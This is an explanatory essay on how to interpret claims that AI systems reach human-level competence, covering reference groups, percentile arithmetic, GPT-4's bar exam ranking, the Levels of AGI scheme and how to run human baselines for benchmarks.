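# Interpreting claims that AI has reached a human level of competence

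## What a claim of human-level competence says

A human-relative claim describes what an AI system can do by comparing it with some group of people. Examples are "it passes the medical licensing exam" and "it writes code like a junior engineer". Companies make these claims when they release a system, and researchers make them when they report scores on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them). A milestone is a human level that someone treats as a step in AI progress, whether they chose it years ahead or after a system reached it.

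Claims of human-level competence can take very different forms, as three examples from 2026 show. In September, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its goal of "having an automated research intern by September of this year". In October, Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, described an experiment at Mercor, a company that hires professionals to build tests for AI systems, under the heading "AI Now Outperforms Junior Accountants". In April, the results table in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) included a row labelled "GDPval (wins or ties)", with 84.9% for the new model. GDPval is OpenAI's collection of office tasks from 44 occupations. A grader compares the model's finished work with a professional's, and the figure is the share of comparisons in which the grader judged the model's work better or equally good.

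### The six parts of a claim

An intern is a job, outperforming is a ranking and 84.9% is a score. To know what any of them asserts, though, a reader needs the same six pieces of information:

1. the tasks;
2. the reference group, meaning the people on the other side of the comparison;
3. the level within that group, which might be its weakest member, its average or its best;
4. the measure, such as a test score, a grader's preference or the time taken;
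5. the conditions, meaning the time, tools, attempts and help that each side had;
6. the reliability required, or how often the system must succeed for the claim to hold.

People who make these claims often leave several of the six unstated, and changing any of them can greatly change the result even if the claim is worded the same way. Mercor's experiment, for example, used simplified tasks from a larger benchmark. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes that benchmark, which was built to cover work like reconciling accounts, posting transactions and producing reports. The best models score 100% on the simplified tasks, but the highest score on the larger benchmark is 71.5%, according to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*.

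Conditions matter at least as much. When Mercor (2026) varied how much a model could spend on each run of that benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went from about 13% under a $1 cap to 56% under a $50 cap. Human help is also a condition. OpenAI notes that people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful research tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range.

Results reported under the same name can come from different measures. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals from the relevant occupation ranked pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses GDPval tasks and also counts wins and ties, but it uses a language model as the judge. In a consistency check, the verdicts of three such judges matched one another only 72 to 77% of the time. Someone who sees a "GDPval win-or-tie rate" in a slide deck can't tell from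 the name whether professionals or a language model judged the work.

The accountant claim is the easiest of the three to take apart, because Barton gives so much of the detail.

| Part | What Barton reports | Missing from Barton's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Four month-end scenarios: find the right numbers in a company's files, do the sums, deliver a table | How much of an accountant's working month such tasks fill |
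| Reference group | Twelve licensed accountants with about five and a half years' experience on average | What makes an accountant "junior" |
| Level | Above the best of the twelve, whose average score was about 37% | Where these twelve stand among junior accountants generally |
| Measure | Accuracy against a rubric, which is an expert's checklist | The score at which a firm would accept the work |
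| Conditions | No AI for the accountants, no colleagues to ask, no prior knowledge of the company | Any time limit, and what the accountants stood to gain from doing well |
| Reliability | Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts | The failure rate an employer would tolerate |

The last row shows a strong result, apparently the strongest, but 20 attempts without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of 14% at the usual 95% level of confidence. A system that fails 14% of the time would still complete 20 independent attempts without a failure about 5% of the time. Four scenarios also provide limited evidence about how the system would perform in a fifth.

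The other two claims leave out more information. A note in the GPT-5.5 announcement gives the conditions (the highest reasoning effort setting, in a research environment), but the announcement doesn't describe the professionals. That information is in Patwardhan and colleagues, who required at least four years' experience and got an average of 14. OpenAI's single figure of 84.9% also doesn't show how many of the results were ties. OpenAI defines "intern" by the work, which is "well-defined research tasks under human direction", some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition specifies the tasks and one of the conditions, but it sets no success rate and isn't based on the measured performance of actual interns.

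### Four readings of partial competence

Most systems that people compare with professionals have partial competence, meaning they are less capable than a full professional. A system can fall short by succeeding only some of the time, doing only some of the tasks, completing only part of each task, or matching only less skilled people.

The claim that a system is half as good as an accountant could describe at least three different systems. If an accountant earns all hundred points on ten tasks with ten checklist points each, each of these systems would earn fifty. An erratic system can do any of the tasks, but each day it gets a different five entirely right and the rest entirely wrong. A specialist system gets the same five right every day, such as the reconciliations, and never manages the rest. A half-finisher earns five points on every task and completes none.

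All three systems score 50 out of 100, but they differ if we run each one three times and count only the tasks it gets right every time. The specialist still gets five. The erratic system averages a little over one if its failures are independent, because a task with an even chance of success has a one in eight chance of succeeding three times in a row. The half-finisher gets zero.

A firm could give the specialist its five tasks and, after a while, stop checking the work closely. Someone has to check everything the erratic system does, which may still be worthwhile where checking is quick and retrying is easy. The half-finisher leaves every task unfinished, and completing someone else's reconciliation can take as long as doing it from scratch.

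The remaining reading, that the system matches less skilled people, describes a fourth system, whose score need not be near 50. The people who wrote Mercor's tasks expected a junior accountant to average 30% on them and a mid-level accountant 55%. A system that scored 30% would therefore match the expected score of a junior and reach a little over half that of a mid-level accountant. Neither comparison would show whether the system makes the kinds of mistakes a junior makes, which matters to a firm whose review process developed around juniors' work.

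Published averages tend to hide whether a system completes some tasks fully or many tasks partly. In *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)*, Vidgen, Fennelly and colleagues (2025) tested models on 200 cases from investment banking, consulting, law and primary medical care. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 64.2%, but earned full marks on only two cases, so the score does not mean that it could take over nearly two thirds of the work. Vidgen and colleagues warn that work short of 100% "might be effectively useless". Whether it is depends on the task, because a memo with one weak paragraph is still usable, but accounts that don't balance have to be corrected.

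### Why the readings come apart

The philosopher Joshua Shepherd's account of skill in *The Shape of Agency* (2021) explains why a single word like "half" cannot cover all this. He treats a profession such as law or medicine as a domain with its own goals and standards of success, and he grades skill within a domain along three dimensions. Height is the success rate at a goal. Breadth is how many of the domain's goals the agent can reach at a given rate. Depth is the range of circumstances in which the agent maintains that height and breadth.

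People can be strong on one dimension and weak on the others. Shepherd takes his examples of partial skill from sport. A long snapper in American football has one job, snapping the ball back between his legs for a kick, and does it almost perfectly. A clay-court specialist in tennis wins often on one surface. A utility infielder in baseball plays several positions fairly well. Their skills are partial in different ways, so it would be odd to single out one of them as half an athlete.

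The specialist accounting system, like a long snapper, has plenty of height and little breadth, while the erratic system is the reverse. The half-finisher is harder to classify because its height depends on what counts as a goal. It succeeds half the time if each checklist point is a goal, but never if the goal is a finished set of accounts, which is what the client is paying for. A less skilled person usually falls somewhat short on all three dimensions at once, so a system that equals a junior's score on one test may be far better or worse than the junior everywhere else.

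Depth is the dimension a test score is least likely to reveal, because a test holds circumstances more or less fixed. Conway-Smith (2026), in *Metacognitive Skill Learning*, uses depth to separate flexible skill from brittle habit. A skilled golfer, for example, adjusts the swing when the wind changes. In accounting, the equivalent of a change in the wind might be a client whose records are a mess or who has asked for the wrong thing. Barton acknowledges that the abilities the experiment did not measure include client communication and asking the right questions.

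Combining the three dimensions into a single grade requires choosing weights. Shepherd sensibly gives extra weight to a domain's central goals and, in some cases, to its more common circumstances. But he accepts that when an agent has poor height and good breadth, its standing may be impossible to settle if people legitimately disagree about which goals are central, as accountants presumably do. "Half as good as an accountant" therefore has no definite value until someone chooses the weights. Anyone who publishes an average has already chosen some, usually by counting every task or every checklist point equally.

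### Scoring against a standard or against other people

A driving test is criterion-referenced, meaning that the examiner holds each candidate to a fixed standard. If everyone drives well, everyone passes. A race is norm-referenced. We know that the runner who came third beat all but two of the field, but not how fast she ran. FairTest's *Criterion- and Standards- Referenced Tests* describes what would happen if examiners ran a driving test like a race. They would rank the candidates against each other, and half would land below the midpoint even if all of them drove safely.

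The psychologist Robert Glaser introduced the term "criterion-referenced" in 1963. The testing specialist James Popham illustrates it in ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014) with a spelling test drawn from a list of 250 hard words. A pupil who spells 90% of them correctly has mastered 90% of the list. Her percentile (the share of the comparison group that she outperforms) could be the 98th or the 30th, depending on how the others did. Popham insists that only the interpretation of a score, never the test itself, is criterion-referenced or norm-referenced. The same is true of the race, where the organisers could use a stopwatch to hold each runner to a qualifying time.

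The GDPval figure is norm-referenced, since its standard is the work a particular professional handed in. If stronger professionals had done the tasks, GPT-5.5 would have scored lower without being any less capable. OpenAI's definition of its research intern is closer to criterion-referenced. Although the name refers to a group of people, the definition describes a body of work, which in principle every system or none could do.

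Barton's accountant claim mixes the two readings, which lead to different conclusions here. GPT-5 scored about 69% on the study's tasks, while the accountants averaged 37%. It was therefore already well ahead of the average junior by the norm-referenced reading, though it still got nearly a third of the marks wrong. An employer could conclude that it beat the accountants in the study, but not that it would get the books right.

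Rankings also stop being informative when scores bunch together at the top, the problem that led Glaser to propose the alternative. His example was teaching so effective that nearly every pupil approached full marks. Mercor had a similar problem with AI models. It designed the accounting study to measure uplift, the gain in a person's performance from having the AI system, but had to give that up because the models alone scored perfectly, leaving no room for improvement.

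### Why people are the yardstick

One could describe an AI system solely by its error rate on a named set of tasks, and for engineers that is often enough. Comparisons with people persist partly because readers already know roughly what people can do. Few members of the public could say what a score of 71.5% on an accounting benchmark means, but nearly everyone has some idea of what an intern can do. However, a job title also suggests a breadth and depth of ability that nobody tested, and readers tend to assume the system has them.

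Another reason to compare AI systems with people is that a system may be substituted for a person. Employers need this comparison to choose between the two or to divide work between them. Anyone trying to anticipate changes in the labour market needs it too. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the usual economic indicators, such as adoption rates and growth attributed to AI, lag behind what the technology can do. Electricity and computers, they note, took years or decades to spread through the economy. Comparing a system's work with a professional's gives an earlier but rougher signal.

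The danger a system adds by helping someone build a weapon or break into a network also depends on how many people could already do so without it. If only a few hundred specialists could, a system that brings novices up to their level adds far more danger than one that saves the specialists an afternoon.

Barton argues that human performance is becoming less useful as a standard for measuring AI. Test-writers keep making tasks harder to find ones that models fail, and some tasks now take several experts tens of hours to build, so no single person could complete them without similar time and help. He observes that cars are useful because they move people at 60 miles an hour, a speed nobody asks people to run. This is a fair point about where benchmarks are heading, but it has less force for employers and safety assessors, who still have to know what happens when a system replaces a particular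 person or assists one. The answer depends on who that person is, since "accountant" covers both a trainee in her first month and a partner with 20 years in practice.

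## Choosing the people to compare with

The same score can put an AI system near the top of one group of people and below the middle of another. This happened when OpenAI compared GPT-4, the language model it released in March 2023, with people taking the American bar exam, which law graduates take to qualify as lawyers.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

Many US states use the same version of the test, the Uniform Bar Exam, which takes 12 hours over two days. Half of its 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and the other half come from six essays and two longer written exercises, such as drafting a memo from a file of documents. Each state sets its own pass mark, most commonly 270.

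In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 298 on a simulated exam, which put it in the top 10% of test takers. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored 213, or around the 10th percentile. Newspapers and legal scholars widely repeated the 90th-percentile figure.

It was hard to tell where that figure came from. The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, doesn't publish percentiles, and OpenAI's report cited no source, according to *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024). Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, did find a footnote in a draft paper by the researchers who had run the simulated exam. They had used a percentile chart from a recent sitting, which was held in Illinois in February 2019, according to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023).

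The month of the bar exam affects the comparison, because most people who take it in February have already failed it. Of the 710 people who took it in Illinois in February 2021, 426 were repeating it. Repeaters do much worse than first-timers, and the state's pass rate in February 2023 was 43%, compared with 68% in July.

Martínez compared the same score, 298, with different groups of people. For July candidates, he used Illinois's July chart. No chart existed for first-time candidates, so he estimated a bell curve of their scores, taking the average from official data on first-timers and the spread from New York's pass rate and pass mark. To represent qualified lawyers, he removed scores below 270 from that curve.

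| GPT-4's percentile among | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

(Martínez's abstract gives 48th for the whole exam among those who passed. His results give 45th, and his tables show 48 for a score of 300, so 45th is probably right for 298. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a later paper on training models for the exam, also has 45th.)

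The apparent speed of progress also depends on the comparison group. GPT-4 was 80 percentile points ahead of GPT-3.5 by OpenAI's figures. The gap was 60 points among first-time candidates, from the 2nd percentile to the 62nd, and 45 points among those who passed.

Martínez also had doubts about the written score. He reproduced the multiple-choice result almost exactly, with 75.6% of answers correct against the original 75.7%. But two of the original researchers, a law professor and an attorney, had graded the written answers by comparing them with good sample answers from past candidates. They had no official marking guide and no training as examiners. Other lawyers who graded a selection blind gave equal or higher marks, which is some reassurance. Still, if the written score was nine points too high on the 200-point scale, GPT-4's written work would fall from the 42nd percentile of first-time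 candidates to the 24th.

Two of the original researchers, Daniel Katz and Michael Bommarito, told Reuters that they stood by the 90th percentile figure. They called it conservative because they had left out GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which they thought had set law students back. Neither point answers the objection that most February candidates have already failed once. The researchers also promised to clear up "points of confusion" in the final version of their paper. That version, *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024), reports a score of 297, enough to pass in every state that uses the exam, but its main text gives no percentile for the exam as a whole.

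Nobody in this dispute denied that GPT-4 had passed, and Martínez accepts that the essay grades would have to be wildly wrong to bring its score below 270. The criterion-referenced claim that it passed therefore held up, but the norm-referenced claim about its rank was true only for a comparison group that few readers would have had in mind.

### Converting a percentile to a selected group

Martínez's figure for candidates who passed follows by arithmetic from his figure for all first-time candidates. Suppose that 60 of 100 candidates pass and that a system outscores 70. The system outscores all 40 who failed, because they have the lowest scores, and 30 of the 60 who passed. It is therefore at the 70th percentile of all candidates and the 50th percentile of those who passed.

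In general, let *q* be the system's percentile in the whole group and *s* the share of the group that qualifies, both written as fractions. The share that doesn't qualify is 1 − *s*, and the system outscores all of it. What remains, *q* − (1 − *s*), is the part of the whole group that qualified and still scored below the system. Dividing by the size of the qualified group gives:

percentile among the qualified = (*q* − (1 − *s*)) / *s*

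If *q* is smaller than 1 − *s*, the system is below everyone who qualified and its percentile is zero. Otherwise, the formula is equivalent to 1 − (1 − *q*) / *s*, which is easier to calculate mentally. Everyone who outscores the system qualifies, so (1 − *q*) / *s* is the share of the qualified group that outscores it.

On Martínez's curve, 31% of first-time candidates score below 270, so *s* is 69%. The 62nd percentile becomes (62 − 31) / 69, or 45%, as he found. The percentile drops further as the group becomes more selective. A system at the 90th percentile of everyone is at the 80th percentile of the top half, the 60th of the top quarter, and the bottom of the top tenth.

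Changing the comparison group can also raise a percentile. People who take the bar exam are a selected group, since they typically have at least seven years of higher education. Suppose they made up 1% of adults and everyone else would score lower than GPT-4. The 62nd percentile of first-time candidates would then be the 99.6th percentile of adults. Under these assumptions, a headline claiming that GPT-4 knew more law than 99% of people would have been about as accurate as the one that ran.

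The formula is exact only if people qualify by the same score used to rank them. Bar exam candidates pass on their combined score on the written and multiple-choice halves, so strong multiple-choice answers can make up for weak essays. Martínez got his 15th percentile by removing everyone with a written score below 135 (half the usual pass mark), as though they had all failed. He concedes that this is unrealistic but expects the errors on the two halves to balance out.

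The method's errors don't balance out, because it gives the lowest possible percentile for both halves of the exam. It assumes that everyone who wrote better essays than GPT-4 passed, but some of them failed because of their multiple-choice scores, so fewer lawyers were ahead of GPT-4 than the method assumes. GPT-4's essays therefore ranked at the 15th percentile or higher among new lawyers. The true figure was probably between the 15th percentile and the 42nd, its rank among all first-time candidates, because good writers are more likely to pass. That still puts GPT-4 behind most new lawyers on the part of the exam that is most like their work.

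The same caution applies when membership in a group depends on a licence or years of experience. Skill usually increases with experience, but only loosely, so the formula gives a lower limit on the system's standing.

### The Levels of AGI scheme

A bar exam has a list of candidates to compare an AI with, but claims about general ability have no such list. In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) tried to settle whom to count. They describe artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. They reviewed nine earlier definitions and noted that a popular one, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, leaves open "which people?"

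Their scheme, which came out of Google DeepMind, grades systems by performance.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems they place there |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 |
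| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) |

A narrow system has to reach the level only on a limited set of tasks, while a general system has to reach it on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated chatbots such as ChatGPT as Emerging overall but Competent at a few things, including short essays and simple coding.

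Above the Emerging level, the percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question. For writing in English, those are adults who are literate and fluent in the language. This is an improvement on "better than humans", because a system can't earn a high grade by outperforming people who never learned the task.

However, level 1 compares a system with unskilled humans and level 2 compares it with skilled adults, which leaves an odd gap. If we count only the candidates who passed the bar as skilled, GPT-4's score is at the 45th percentile. That is short of Competent, so on this exam GPT-4 is only Emerging. That level is for systems "somewhat better than an unskilled human", which is a strange description of a system that outscored nearly half of newly qualified lawyers. The grade changes if we compare GPT-4 with other groups. It is Competent compared with all first-time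 candidates, and Expert or just short of it compared with the February candidates.

Morris and colleagues run into the same difficulty with DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator. They rate it Expert because it makes better images than most people can draw. But their own rule is to compare it with adults who can draw, and "most people" here means adults in general, many of whom draw badly.

The difference could be very large. Suppose one adult in ten draws well, and an image generator beats the other nine but not that one. It is better than 90% of adults but at the bottom of those who draw well, who are the comparison group under the rule. To reach the 90th percentile of that group, it would have to beat 99% of all adults.

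One can defend the rating by setting a low bar for who counts as skilled. Literacy and fluency are a fairly low bar for writing, and nearly every adult can draw something. DALL-E 2 may well have been Expert if anyone who can sketch a recognisable house counts, but the fact that it beat most people is hardly evidence that it was Expert among working illustrators. The rule needs a threshold for each skill, and for drawing, the choice of threshold largely determines the grade. Morris and colleagues call their placements approximate and say that firm ones would require a standard set of tasks, but firm placements would also require a standard set of people to compare with.

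### Three proposals for whom to count

Skilled adults are the natural comparison group when the question is whether a system could replace a worker, because the system would be replacing someone with that skill. If a publisher needs someone to translate from Polish, knowing that a system does it better than people who don't speak Polish doesn't help the publisher decide whether the system could do the job.

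Google DeepMind researchers have since proposed a different comparison group for generality. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), including Morris, want to compare AI systems with people on ten broad mental abilities, among them memory, attention, reasoning and social cognition. Everyone uses these abilities, so no trade or profession can supply the skilled adults. They propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, the equivalent of an American high school.

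The sample is broad because it is meant to cover the full range of human ability. It is limited to adults with some education because many real situations call for knowledge that people develop by adulthood and improve through schooling. This limit makes the test somewhat harder for the system. If 60% of a country's adults had finished secondary school, a system at the 70th percentile of all adults would fall between the 50th and 70th percentiles of the sample, assuming that people with more schooling tend to score higher.

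A sample like this would include very few tax lawyers or heart surgeons, so it can't show whether a system could do their jobs. Burnell and colleagues warn that even a highly representative sample is unlikely to capture everything people can do, and that anyone who deploys a system still has to test it on the actual work.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing AI systems with the whole world population. The paper criticises AI researchers for tending to compare systems with whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators and online crowd workers. Many of these people come from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries. If one test uses graduate students and another uses crowd workers, "human level" means something different on each, and nobody can compare the results.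 Using the same reference group for every test would make them comparable.

Nobody has tested the whole world's population, so Romero and colleagues estimate how it would perform. They take questions from public tests, including PISA and TIMSS, two international surveys of schoolchildren. They give a language model each question, its success rate among the people who took the test and a description of them. The model predicts what share of everyone alive would answer correctly, allowing for age, access to schooling, language and how much people forget after they leave school. The researchers use these predictions to build common scales of difficulty.

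To check the method, the researchers had the model predict a test's full-sample results from those of a subgroup, and reported low errors for the best version. This is encouraging but limited, because everyone in the check had taken one of the tests. The people hardest to predict are those who never would, such as an elderly farmer who left school at ten. The world figures therefore depend heavily on what a language model has learned about such people.

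Even if the estimates were perfect, comparing a system with the world population would be a poor guide to hiring. Hardly anyone alive could pass the bar exam, so a system that narrowly failed it would still outperform almost everyone. Romero and colleagues use a logarithmic scale, which can at least distinguish a skill that one person in a hundred has from one that one in a thousand has.

### Labels without agreed members

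Most claims label the group of people being compared with AI instead of describing the sample. "Expert", "median human" and "junior" are among the most common labels, and none has an agreed definition of who it includes.

On their Levels of AGI scale, Morris and colleagues reserve "Expert" for systems that match the top tenth of skilled adults, but benchmark builders often use the word for anyone with the right training. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, Romero and colleagues put the average score of experts in the field at about 70%. A company could fairly call a system that scores 75% "expert-level" because it beat that average. On the Levels of AGI scale, the same system would be roughly Competent, because beating the average specialist falls far short of beating nine specialists in ten.

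A "median human" has to be the median of some group, just as a percentile does. Going by Illinois pass rates, the median bar candidate passes in July but fails in February. The phrase is even less clear when it covers several abilities, because hardly anyone is in the middle on all of them. If Burnell's ten abilities were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all ten. Real abilities tend to go together, so the true share is higher, but it is still less than half. A system that beats the median on every ability therefore does something most people can't, and calling it "as good as the median human" understates its performance.

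"Junior" may be the loosest of the three. It can refer to time in the job, rank or skill, and these needn't agree. Barton's junior accountants averaged several years' experience, while another firm might use the word for people in their first year. If a firm promotes its best juniors early, the people who still have the title are weaker than the group that joined with them, so a system could come to match the firm's juniors without improving. The February bar candidates are a similar group, since most of them are retaking the exam after failing it in July.

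### Choosing the group from the decision

When someone is deciding whether to use an AI system for a task, the right people to compare it with are usually those who would otherwise do the task. In 2023, a law firm deciding whether GPT-4 could draft memos in place of a new associate should have compared it with recently qualified lawyers, mostly on the written half of the bar exam. GPT-4 scored below their average.

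A tenant who faces eviction and can't afford a lawyer would otherwise do the legal work alone, so the relevant comparison is with people who have no legal training. GPT-4 was far ahead of nearly all of them on the exam, so the same score that should have put off the law firm might reasonably have interested the tenant. The 90th percentile of February candidates was the wrong figure for both. Martínez worries that the publicity would lead people to represent themselves badly in court, and he may be right, because exam results may not carry over to real cases.

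Martínez applies much the same reasoning to his own percentiles. In the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, he says that first-time candidates are generally the fairest comparison, but that those who passed are the right one if the percentile is meant to reflect an actual lawyer. Even this comparison is imperfect, because a candidate gains almost nothing by scoring 330 when 270 is enough. The scores therefore partly reflect how hard lawyers tried once they expected to pass.

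Some tasks wouldn't get done without the system, so there is nobody to compare it with. A charity with no budget for translators may only need to know whether a translation is accurate enough to use, and a fixed standard is more useful for that than a percentile. Researchers are often not choosing between a system and a person, so they should choose a comparison group that fits their question. A broad sample of adults suits a question about generality, while comparing results across tests calls for the same population on each test.

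Whoever makes the claim should choose the comparison group before seeing the score, because almost any system can be above average in some group if there are enough to choose from. They should also say how people came to be in the group and who had already left it, and publish the raw score next to the percentile. OpenAI published GPT-4's score of 298 points, which allowed Martínez to re-rank it among people OpenAI hadn't considered.

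## Measuring people and systems on equal terms

Martínez could re-rank GPT-4 because law graduates already take the bar exam and there are official statistics on their scores. Most tests for AI systems have no human candidates, so anyone who wants a human baseline has to find people, give them the tasks and score their work. A human baseline is the measured performance of a sample of the reference group on the same tasks as the system.

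Researchers have sometimes measured human performance carelessly. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) examined several claims that a system had outperformed people. One claim about image classification rested on a single human annotator. Another concerned SuperGLUE, a set of language tests on which models had overtaken the human score. Basic facts about the people tested were missing, including how many there were, how researchers had recruited them and how much their results varied.

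### Running a human baseline

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives detailed guidance on reporting a human baseline, as part of 28 proposed criteria for reports on whether AI systems could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. The list was revised after 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies commented on it. The criteria cover only reporting, so a badly designed experiment can satisfy them if the report describes it fully. Little of the guidance on human baselines is specific to weapons, though, and together with Cowley and colleagues' advice on running experiments, it covers the whole procedure.

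Researchers first draw a sample from the reference group. McCaslin and colleagues want the report to give the number of people, their qualifications and how the researchers found them. For "experts", the report should state their field and level of education or experience. It should also disclose anything that might skew the sample, such as taking every expert from one research group. Members of the research team shouldn't take part.

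Participants then need a reason to try. Unlike AI systems, people tire over a long test, and some will do just enough to get paid. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate good practice with an invented study in which 15 biologists earn $200 an hour, plus a bonus of $50 to $200 for scores above 60%, and afterwards report how hard they tried. Cowley and colleagues recommend a small pilot to check whether the pay is fair, the instructions are clear and the work is more taxing than expected. For online crowd workers, they suggest adding attention checks and easy questions to catch people who aren't trying. Researchers should set the rules for discarding results beforehand, because every low score they remove raises the human average.

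Both sides should get the same items and instructions, with the items in a random order for each person so that fatigue doesn't always affect the same ones. *CogGym* (2026) describes a way to do this on a large scale. Its developers convert psychology experiments into a common format that they can run on both AI models and online participants. (They want to know whether models behave as people do, which is a different question from whether models get the right answer.)

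The same test items can place different demands on people and models. If people have to remember a long list, for example, the test also measures their memory, while a model can keep the list in its input. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* discusses Firestone's distinction between performance, which is what a test records, and competence, which is the underlying ability. The way a task is presented can lower the performance of a person or machine that has the competence. Researchers may therefore have to adapt the task, for instance by letting people take notes, and they should report any such differences. They should also report whether people took a shortened test or answered only the questions in their own specialty.

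McCaslin and colleagues ask evaluators to report how much time people were allowed, how much they spent, and what resources they had, such as internet access. They recommend test conditions close to those of the situation the test is meant to represent. For an employer, that would mean letting accountants use their usual software. Anyone testing people remotely also has to make sure they aren't secretly using a chatbot.

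Graders shouldn't know who or what produced the answers they score. The evaluation report should state whether they knew, how many graders marked each answer and how often they agreed. It is harder to hide the source from a language model grader, because it can recognise work from its own model family and score it more favourably.

The report needs to give the same statistics for people as for the system, including the uncertainty. The experts in the invented study average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. A system that scored 68% would be above the average of these 15 people, but the average of all such experts might be higher.

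Uncertainty about an average is different from the spread among individuals. If 15 experts' scores give an interval of 52% to 72% for the average, the standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) is about 19 points. Many experts would therefore score outside that range, though a reader who sees only the interval could easily think that nearly all of them score within it. Testing more people would narrow the interval but leave the spread as it is.

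Some baselines are illegal to run, or too expensive or dangerous. In that case, McCaslin and colleagues want the report to explain why the baseline was not run and to offer another point of comparison, such as thresholds set by a panel of experts.

Few institutions require all of this. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) examines the checklists that authors complete for ACL and NeurIPS, two large AI conferences. Both include questions about human participants' instructions and pay, but neither has a targeted question for 14 of the paper's 22 concerns about evaluation. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three company reports from spring 2025 against the STREAM criteria and found that they differed noticeably, but that companies could improve a good deal by copying one another's best practices.

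### How many people a claim needs

Suppose a system outscores everyone in a random sample of *n* people from the reference group. Let *p* be the share of the whole group that it would outscore, which is its true percentile written as a fraction. Each person in the sample has a probability *p* of scoring below the system, so the probability that all *n* do is *p*ⁿ.

If *p* is low, beating everyone would take a lot of luck. The usual convention is to rule out any value of *p* that would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. The lowest value that survives is the one for which *p*ⁿ = 0.05, which gives:

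95% lower bound on the percentile = 0.05^(1/*n*)

The bound is the 78th percentile for 12 people but only the 5th for one person, so beating a single annotator is almost no evidence of the system's rank among people.

Turning the formula round gives the number of people that a claim needs. The last column allows for one person who beats the system.

| Percentile to support | People needed if the system beats everyone | People needed if one person beats it |
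|---|---|---|
| 50th | 5 | 8 |
| 90th | 29 | 46 |
| 95th | 59 | 93 |
| 99th | 299 | 473 |

A study therefore needs only a few people to show that a system is better than the median member of a group, if the system really is much better. Showing that it belongs in the top 1% takes hundreds of people, and few studies of professionals can recruit that many. If even one of 12 people beats the system, the bound drops from the 78th percentile to the 66th.

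The bound is a minimum, not an estimate. A system at the 90th percentile would beat all 12 people about 28% of the time, so that result is consistent with the 90th percentile or the 99th.

The formula assumes random sampling, and people who sign up for studies are rarely a random sample. If the best fifth of a profession is too busy or expensive to take part, the sample represents only the other four fifths. For a system that beats all 12 participants, the lower bound is then that it outperforms 78% of those four fifths, which puts it at about the 62nd percentile of the whole profession. Participants who trained together or work for the same firm also provide less information than the same number of unconnected people.

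Another assumption is that scores contain no noise, but an excellent accountant can have a bad afternoon and score below a system she would usually beat. The bound then applies to people's scores on one sitting, and the system's rank by ability could be lower. Longer tests and repeated sittings reduce this problem, but testing more people doesn't. Testing more people also doesn't make up for a narrow test. If 299 participants all did the same four tasks, their scores could establish a system's rank only on those tasks.

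Claims about the average person's score require a different calculation. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a sample of 12 people estimates the average to within about 13 points either way, with 95% confidence. Estimating it to within five points takes about 64 people.

### Twelve accountants at Mercor

The accountant study shows how much these choices matter. According to Barton, the 12 accountants' accuracy averaged 37% and ranged from 0% to about 90%, and most of their attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 took under ten minutes for each of its 20 perfect attempts.

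No accountant got full marks on any task, so the model outscored all 12 and the lower bound is the 78th percentile. This is strong evidence that the model beats the typical member of whatever group these accountants represent. It would have to outscore another 17 people, without exception, to support a claim that it ranks in the top tenth.

It is less clear what group the participants represent. Barton calls them junior, but the typical participant would have met two of Mercor's criteria for an expert. In *Accounting Expert*, an advertisement for people to score work by AI systems and humans, Mercor looks for at least five years' experience, slightly less than the participants' average, and strongly prefers a licence like theirs. It also asks for a background at a leading global firm or in a senior role at a large company, which the participants may not have had.

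The scores offer some support for the label "junior". The average was only a little over a quarter of the way from the task writers' forecast for a junior accountant (30%) to their forecast for a mid-level one (55%). But nobody tested a mid-level group to check those forecasts. A headline could also have accurately called the same 12 people licensed accountants, which would have sounded considerably more alarming.

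The task writers originally set out to defeat AI models, so they added realistic but hard-to-spot requirements. The requirements built on one another, and a single overlooked number could produce a very low score. The average of 37% therefore doesn't mean that accountants get most of their work wrong.

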